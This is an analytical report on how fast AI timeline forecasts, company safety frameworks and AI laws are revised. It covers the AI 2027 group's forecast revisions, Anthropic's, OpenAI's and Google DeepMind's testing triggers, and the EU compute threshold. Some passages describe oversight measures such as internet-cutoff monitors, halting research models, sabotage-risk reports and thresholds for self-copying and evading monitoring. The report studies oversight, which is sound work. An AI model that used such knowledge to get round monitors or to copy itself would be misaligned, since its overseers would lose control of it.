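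The group calculated that *AI 2027* doesn't reach a speedup of 1.7 until around April 2027, so reality was five months ahead of the scenario. This result can differ from the August grade of 70 to 90% because that grade covered many subjects, including benchmarks and revenue, while the new comparison covered only the speed of AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule.

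The group used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Benchmark gains and their effect on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
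| Speedup reported by employees | Mid-2028 |

These dates aren't independent, because most of the methods behind them use data from Anthropic. The first method also relies on a small and unusual subset of the model's runs. If the model gave the observed speedup less than a 4% chance because some of its assumptions were wrong, the few runs that happen to match the speedup may not predict what comes next correctly. The group looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion.

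### A second sign of acceleration

Two weeks later, METR reported that pretraining loss at OpenAI had begun to fall about seven times as fast as before. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI had published it for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

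This doesn't mean that AI was becoming useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models are taught to solve problems and write code after pretraining, in a stage that doesn't affect the loss. Two broader measures of ability showed no matching break. To explain the gap, METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is still a hypothesis.

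The break may also be a one-time recovery. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, around March 2026. If so, the rate since February is a poor guide to the next few years.

### How large are the revisions?

The November dates are for a superhuman AI researcher, while the earlier headline dates were for an automated coder. A superhuman researcher must do all the coding as well as choose and interpret experiments, so it should arrive no earlier than the coder. Comparing the August forecast of "November 2027" with the November forecast of "2027" would make a large change look tiny, so the table includes the August forecasts for both milestones.

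| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | January 2030 or later |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

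Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier by about 16 months, then 7, then 12 to 24. Lifland's moved by about 19 months, then 6, then at least 24. On average, Kokotajlo's dates moved by about a year per quarter and Lifland's by slightly more. In the slowest period, from April to August, the dates moved by only four or five months per quarter.

The last change was very large for a plan that depends on what happens by the end of 2027. A straight line through Lifland's August figures gives about an 18% chance of an automated coder by then, so his chance of a superhuman researcher by the same date could hardly have been higher. In November he thought a superhuman researcher by then was more likely than not. That is a revision of at least 32 points in less than three months, which implies a staleness loss of about 0.1, ten times the example limit.

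### New data or a new model?

The December 2025 dates came with a new model, so their difference from the *AI 2027* dates is a poor measure of how much the world had changed. Much of the April revision came from new data, but some came from METR's new tasks and Kokotajlo's judgement of what an automated coder would need. In August the group changed its dates only a little, despite large changes to its methods.

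The November change came mainly from data. The group kept its existing model, selected the runs that matched METR's estimate and got a median of February 2027. The simple uplift formula also gives an earlier date with new inputs. In August, Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2, half of the 4 that Anthropic's employees had reported. The reported figure has since risen to 12. With half of that, the formula would give a date around the end of August 2027 for an automated coder, about nine months earlier than before. The comparison is rough because the newer figure covers research work in general, not just coding.

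A new forecasting model can make an old forecast obsolete, just as new data can. But forecasters revise their models irregularly, when somebody finds a mistake or has a better idea. Counting those revisions as evidence of how fast AI is changing would overstate the pace.

### Does changing direction discredit the model?

The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. It opened its April update with the reminder "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A sceptic could conclude that the model contains little information and mostly reflects the latest news. The group replies that it has always given wide ranges and expects to revise them as evidence arrives.

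The changes in direction are a weak objection, since a rational forecaster can't know which way her next revision will go. The size of the changes is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo. In August his 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 months if the distribution is bell-shaped. His next revision was about that large, although it was for a more distant milestone. A forecaster should expect that much movement over the whole time a question is open, not in one quarter. Lifland's range was wide enough that a two-year shift was compatible with it.

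In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are now revising their timelines too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, and that METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out. He also notes that METR studied only AI research. Automating that work might not quickly produce AI that outperforms experts in every field, because data from other fields may be hard to collect.

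OpenAI's and Google's data on their own everyday use of AI also give reason for caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with extrapolated METR time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, AI's performance in real work would lag the extrapolation by about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag could be longer.

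The model still helps show which facts matter. Anyone who thinks the true speedup from AI is 1.3 instead of 1.7 can enter 1.3 and see how the dates change. But the November forecast depends on a speedup that outsiders can't verify, and a better estimate of it could move the dates by many months in either direction.

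## Company safety frameworks: when they require a new assessment

An AI company that tests a model for dangerous abilities, finds none and keeps improving it is relying on a forecast that no later version will become dangerous before the next test. The test shows only what the model could do at the time. If Anthropic's models started improving about twice as fast in 2026, as METR estimated, the company's test results began to go out of date about twice as fast.

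A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for this cycle of testing. It lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving people with basic training serious help with biological weapons. It sets a threshold for each ability and describes the protections the company intends to have in place when a model crosses one. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a plan.

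Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Company | First version | Versions so far | Latest version | What sets off a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last report, or a much more capable or riskier model |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 | 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model |
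| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 4 | 3.1 (April 2026) | Continuing tests throughout a model's life |

### The arithmetic of a compute trigger

Early versions of these frameworks were more exact about timing than the current ones. In 2023, Anthropic committed to retesting its models whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It also aimed for enough margin that a model that passed would still be below the threshold with six times as much effective compute.

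If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor of k is

12 × log k / log g.

The first version of OpenAI's framework required a new assessment after a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's required one after a sixfold increase. The table gives the number of months between assessments under each rule.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger |
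|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 times | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 81 times | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The first and last rows come from an example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If the rate of progress doubles, two such years fit into one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

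The last column also shows how long Anthropic's sixfold margin would have lasted. At tenfold growth a year, the company would have reached the fourfold trigger after 7.2 months and the end of the margin after 9.3. It would have had 2.1 months to run its tests and, if the model was too close to the threshold, to add protections. At twentyfold growth a year, it would have had 1.6 months.

The advantage of a compute trigger over a calendar review is that it requires assessments more often when progress speeds up. But Anthropic's three-month limit would nearly always have come first, because effective compute would have to grow more than 256-fold a year to quadruple sooner. When the company lengthened the limit to six months in 2024, the required growth fell to 16-fold a year.

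### Gains that a compute trigger misses

The compute trigger works only if a model's abilities rise in step with its effective compute. But companies also improve models after pretraining by training them to reason, giving them better software or letting them work longer on each problem, and some of these improvements need little extra training compute. For example, better software nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a programming benchmark without any change to the model.

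Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, a rough guide to the effective compute used in pretraining, suggest that the missing gains are large. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general ability. The contrast between loss and ability is sharper among OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
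|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o and gained 10 points. The o3 model gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss. A rule that tracked only pretraining would have required a new assessment for GPT-4.5 but might not have required one for o3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, ability at a fixed pretraining loss has risen 52% as fast as the ability of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). On that estimate, a trigger tied to pretraining would miss about half of all progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

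Anthropic set the three-month limit between assessments to catch gains from improvements made after pretraining. It doubled the limit to six months in October 2024, about a month after OpenAI released its first model trained to reason step by step. Such improvements then became much more important, so the change came at a bad time.

### How Anthropic moved from tests to reports

Anthropic had practical reasons for the longer interval. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reports that its last evaluations before the change finished three days late. The company said the delay had improved their quality, and that a three-month cycle had made teams run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. This is a real drawback of frequent review, because a rushed test can miss an ability the model already has, even if the test is repeated every three months.

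Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold margin. In one subject area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the margin, and it admitted that it had relied on rough predictions because its methods couldn't predict with confidence what a model with six times the effective compute would do. The new version instead required a general argument that models were far enough from each threshold, with informal estimates of how further progress would change the results.

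Two small revisions followed in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1 added a threshold for weapons development and split the AI research threshold in two, and version 2.2 narrowed the security standard. Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and four more versions followed by July. The average gap between versions has been about four months, but gaps have ranged from 13 months at the start to four to six weeks in the spring and summer of 2026.

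Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, it must also analyse that model separately. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that decision to do the same.

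Under the calendar rule alone, readers may have to rely on a description that is seven months old, because a report can describe the company as it was a month before publication and the next report can come six months later. If effective compute grows twentyfold a year, it would rise 5.7-fold in that time, well above the old fourfold trigger. The separate analyses should fill the gap between reports, but they depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous, and "significantly" has no numerical definition.

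### OpenAI's assessments move into training

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends actions, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees both groups. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release.

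Tying assessments to releases can leave a model unassessed during development. OpenAI can hardly apply safeguards to a Critical model during development without knowing that it is Critical. This gap became important in 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

By then the company was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, along with new monitoring that raised computing costs by about 20%. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind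 used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, with a review before each move to the next stage. The company now trains its frontier models without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software stops a job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

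These are triggered reviews with very short delays. They don't require anyone to forecast when a model will become dangerous, but they respond only to events that someone thought to monitor. A model that gained a dangerous ability without trying to reach the internet would not be reassessed until the next planned review.

OpenAI has published only two versions of its framework in three years, but it has revised its approach more often than that. Much of the change has come in separate announcements, including one in May on how its practices fit new laws (OpenAI, 2026).

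### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to stating the forecast openly. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "early warning" tests that the company would run often enough to alert it before a model reached a dangerous level. In the framework's first version, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model.

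Early warning works only if the tests measure something that rises before the dangerous ability does and the company knows roughly how long the rise takes. A score halfway to the alarm level might come a year before that level is reached, or only a month before, because benchmark scores tend to follow S-curves.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists later versions of its framework from February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, each seven to nine months after the one before. The framework now describes protocols for detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the latest version is better overall and has a stronger security standard, but still relies on the company's own judgement and has little outside accountability.

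### Categories and thresholds that stopped fitting

Some of the original thresholds changed before any model crossed them. The first version of Anthropic's framework required stronger protections for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first described, would not justify those protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt further testing.

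OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. Five months later, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a threshold for harmful manipulation as part of a wider set of risks. The two categories overlap a good deal, so outsiders can infer little from a dropped category about whether the danger has receded. In April 2026 Google DeepMind merged its categories for misaligned AI and for AI that does machine learning research.

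OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level has risen quickly. It was Low in December 2024, when AI Digest opened its forecasting survey, and had reached Critical, the highest level, by September 2026. That is three steps in 21 months, an average of seven months per step, although the ratings are not strictly comparable because OpenAI abolished the two lowest levels in between.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define, and the company has conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic added the threshold in 2024, split it in 2025 and revised the wording twice in 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold means twice the progress in AI abilities, not researchers who are twice as productive. In July it settled an open question by deciding that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep the overall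 pace the same.

The changes make successive assessments hard to compare. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two thresholds whose definitions have changed since the previous report. When models are below one of these thresholds in both reports, the two findings use different definitions, so the squared revision has no meaning, as with the expert panel's question about rapid progress.

### Tests that models outgrew

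Even if a company's threshold stays the same, the company can lose its means of checking whether a model is below it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies defend their releases partly by showing that the risk can't exceed some level. A test supports that argument while models fail it. Once they pass, the result shows only the minimum ability they have, not the maximum.

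The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had this problem with its simulated company networks, which models try to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the small, weakly defended network, in April 2026. AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberate weaknesses.

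The Zero Energy test network took five months to design and build, and the first models to beat it did so the first time the institute tested them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

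The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore don't indicate what a member of the public could do with the released model, but they show that a test can take longer to build than it stays useful. Reviewing the same test more often would not have helped, because the institute would have had to start building the next network before it knew whether models could beat this one.

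Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that such conclusions were getting harder to reach with confidence and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had therefore promised to report on the sabotage risk of every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

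### Fifteen days in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show how fast an assessment can change between scheduled reports. In the 26 October version, the company did not suggest that it was close to its threshold for automated AI research. In the 2 November version, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had once noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold.

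Under the calendar rule, the next Risk Report after August's was not due until February 2027. The August report covered models as of mid-July, and METR published its outside review on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but it had doubts about the early warning, which may have been due in July and came in November.

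The announcement was a forecast: according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said its decision reflected what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy allows a decision based on expected progress because the threshold covers a doubling that the company observes or expects.

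When a company can use a forecast to decide that it has met a threshold, it has more time to prepare, but the decision is harder for outsiders to check. A filing has to warn investors about risks, so the change in wording may reflect legal caution as well as new evidence. That makes fifteen days a doubtful measure of how fast the facts changed.

### A proposal to pace progress by prediction

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a trigger that several companies could share. He wants them to track perplexity, which carries the same information as pretraining loss, and to adopt common limits based on this and other measurements. No company would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one of these measurements.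 He also quotes a METR employee who considers it much better than computing power alone, because better use of computing power explains much of the recent acceleration.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed the wider plan at the end of the month. It would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the plan does not specify the first limit or how a company would show that it had passed the first check, on how well people can monitor a model.

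How often such a trigger would fire depends on the size of each step. If companies had to stop for a review whenever the loss fell by 0.02, they would have stopped every 11 months at the rate METR calculated for OpenAI up to February 2026, and about every six weeks at the rate since then. Reviews every six months would have been more than frequent enough in the first period but far too infrequent in the second.

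Kaplan, writing for Anthropic on 4 December, agreed that loss is useful for research because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as a limit for three reasons. Loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning. A company can change the number by adjusting its training or the format of the test. And a cap on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

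Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable between companies. Kaplan, who offered to share data with OpenAI and others, would combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Some of these are harder to define than loss, as Anthropic's trouble with its research threshold shows, so the combination would be less precise but cover more of what matters.

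If Ivanov's rough estimate applied to the leading companies, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large slowdown, and a review trigger based on loss would catch about half of the progress. The objection that companies could manipulate this measure seems more serious, because competitive pressure would give them a reason to do so.

### Do frequent rewrites weaken the commitments?

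Critics can point to several revisions that loosened the companies' own requirements. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline under the old one. In May 2025, about a week before it first put its next security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

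The largest change was to Anthropic's promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed the company to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its main competitors are taking similar care. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones.

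*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't share them. This describes the text fairly, but it supports the critics' main point. If the company can remove a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can infer little from it about what the company will do then.

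The stronger argument for revising thresholds is that fixed ones would have been worse. A company still following its 2023 rules would be protecting against self-copying at a level it no longer considers dangerous and relying on a sixfold margin it can't measure. Some revisions have also added obligations. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports, and since April 2026 the trust that oversees it has been able to demand an outside review of them.

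This reply justifies frequent changes to tests and definitions, which go out of date along with the models. It is a much weaker justification for changing what a company must do once a model crosses a threshold. Faster progress does not show that a pause has become less necessary. Anthropic's case for dropping its promise depends on how competitors behave, not on new benchmark scores.

Anthropic publishes each new version of its framework by the day it takes effect and lists the changes, which makes any loosening of the rules easy to see but doesn't prevent it. A company could answer more of the criticism by completing any assessment already due under the old rules before applying the new ones. Under that approach, Anthropic would still have recorded its three-day delay as a breach, as it did, and could have argued for a longer interval afterwards.

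## Laws and official reports: how often they are reviewed

Anthropic rewrote parts of its safety framework within weeks in 2026, but amending a law usually takes many months. Lawmakers therefore have to choose figures that will still make sense long after they vote. Several AI laws set an amount of computation above which a model's developer has extra duties. Choosing that amount requires at least an implicit forecast of which models will deserve attention in later years.

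### The forecast in the EU's threshold

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

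Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the best available measure for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. Compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, and a company can estimate it before training starts.

The threshold was meant to pick out the leading models. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that the Commission is expected to adjust as technology changes.

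When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the figure fitted that purpose well. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, count four models above 10^25 operations at the end of that year. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about five times the threshold. But the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and unless that growth stopped, a fixed number could not keep picking out only the leading models.

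Developers' duties started in August 2025, about 20 months after the agreement that set the threshold, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, about 32 months after it. At the earlier growth rate, the largest training runs would have become 40 to 73 times as large over those 32 months.

### How many models have passed the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, on a list that ends around mid-2025. It found another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might be above it. Many companies don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from hardware, spending or benchmark scores. Estimates from benchmark scores are typically wrong by a factor of about two, so a model near the threshold could be put on the wrong side of it.

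Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed the threshold by projecting the total computing power available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
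| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI had found 24 models by the end of 2024. If nine more appeared in each half of 2025, the total at the end of that year would have been 42, close to the median forecast of 45. Kumar and Manning report that their method's ranges contained all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023.

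Other forecasts show how uncertain the number is. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), projected how many models would be above 10^25 operations on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across the three dates, its projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to be much use to a regulator deciding how many people to hire.

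Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database.

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. An official count should be based on that list. The figures above don't count the models that the EU regulates, because some models aren't offered in Europe and companies that modify a model may acquire duties of their own.

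### Should the threshold go up or down?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

In Kumar and Manning's forecast, raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, delays growth in the number of models above it by about two years. The median estimate is 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026. By the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed the higher threshold, and the Commission would need to raise it again.

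One could also argue for lowering the threshold, because better algorithms let a new model match an older one with less compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model trained in December 2026 would need only a twenty-seventh of the compute to match one from December 2023, so the equivalent of 10^25 operations would be about 3.7 × 10^23. A regulator who wanted to cover every model with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 would have to lower the threshold far and regulate a huge number of models.

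This disagreement depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or every model above a fixed level of ability, which somebody has to decide because more data can't settle it. The official explanation supports the first reading, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model that uses less compute if it is equally capable.

A relative threshold would not need repeated increases. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. But a company's duties would then depend on its rivals. It might begin a training run above the threshold and finish below it because a rival had announced a larger model. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could time their announcements to move the threshold.

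### Who can change the EU's number

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure that fills in or updates details of existing legislation. The Act requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for checking whether a change is needed.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, can block a delegated act. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three, according to the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The act can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object. A new number chosen by the Commission may therefore not take effect for six months, during which the largest training runs would roughly double at the usual growth rate.

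Legal procedure has not been the main cause of delay. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments in September on a possible update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Nine months later, the Commission still hadn't committed itself to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The amendments to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 did not change the threshold.

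Guidelines are quicker to change, since Parliament and the Council have no period in which to object. In 2025 the Commission consulted on a definition of a general-purpose model that included a threshold of 10^22 operations, then raised it to 10^23 in the final version that July. The law firm Orrick, which compared the two texts in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the guidelines to keep changing with the technology. Guidelines only explain how the Commission reads the law, and a court could read it differently.

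### The rest of the EU timetable

The AI Act does set dates for reviewing its other parts. The table lists the main ones from the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

| Subject of the Commission's review | Interval | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | 1 year | August 2025 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | 3 years | August 2028 |
| New high-risk areas, transparency rules and supervision | 4 years | August 2028 |
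| The whole Act | 4 years | August 2029 |

The timetable sets no review date for the figure that goes out of date most predictably, though it sets one for almost everything else. The first review of the whole Act comes five years after it took effect. If training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year until then, the largest would be 1,000 to 3,000 times as big as when the Act took effect.

A review also doesn't change the law by itself. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses by delegated act, but a new ban needs legislation. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law.

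For general-purpose models, much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025 after about nine months of drafting. The amended Act requires the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, to monitor the code "regularly" but gives no interval. Under the code, companies that sign it must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

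### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend any changes. Unlike the European Commission, the department can't make those changes itself, so the legislature has to pass a new law. Most Californian laws take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a recommendation from January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. Without legislation, the state has much narrower powers, such as accepting federal rules in place of its own incident-reporting requirements.

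New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. New York normally allows 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so the office could adopt one within a few months, but it probably couldn't change a definition in the law itself.

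| Law or code | Review interval | Reviewer | Change possible without a new law | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | None | Commission | The threshold itself | Usually 3 to 6 months after adoption |
| EU code of practice | "Regularly" | Commission and AI Board | The code | About 9 months for the first version |
| SB 53 definitions | 1 year, from 2027 | Department of Technology | None | About a year after a recommendation |
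| RAISE Act rules | Set by the new office's work | Department of Financial Services | Detailed rules | At least 2 months |

New York and California both use revenue as well as compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York replaced its compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Better algorithms don't make this revenue threshold outdated. It will cover more companies as the industry grows, and the largest will remain covered. However, a company with little revenue could train a dangerous model and avoid the extra duties.

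### Two official reports on different schedules

Governments and universities also publish assessments of AI that lawmakers rely on. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Its writers decided that a yearly report was too slow, so they added two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026.

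The first edition's account of the best results on difficult tests was out of date before publication. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced o3's record scores 15 days later. Bengio added a note about o3 before the report came out in late January, which probably helped readers more than an update several months later would have.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence asks a panel of experts for a broad assessment every five years, and published reports in 2016 and 2021. In September 2021, the panel described independent mathematical discovery as a challenge that AI had not yet met. That description stayed accurate for about four years and eight months if one counts to May 2026, when an AI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. A less strict reader might count only two years and three months, to December 2023, when Google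 DeepMind reported that a language model combined with an automated search had found new mathematical constructions.

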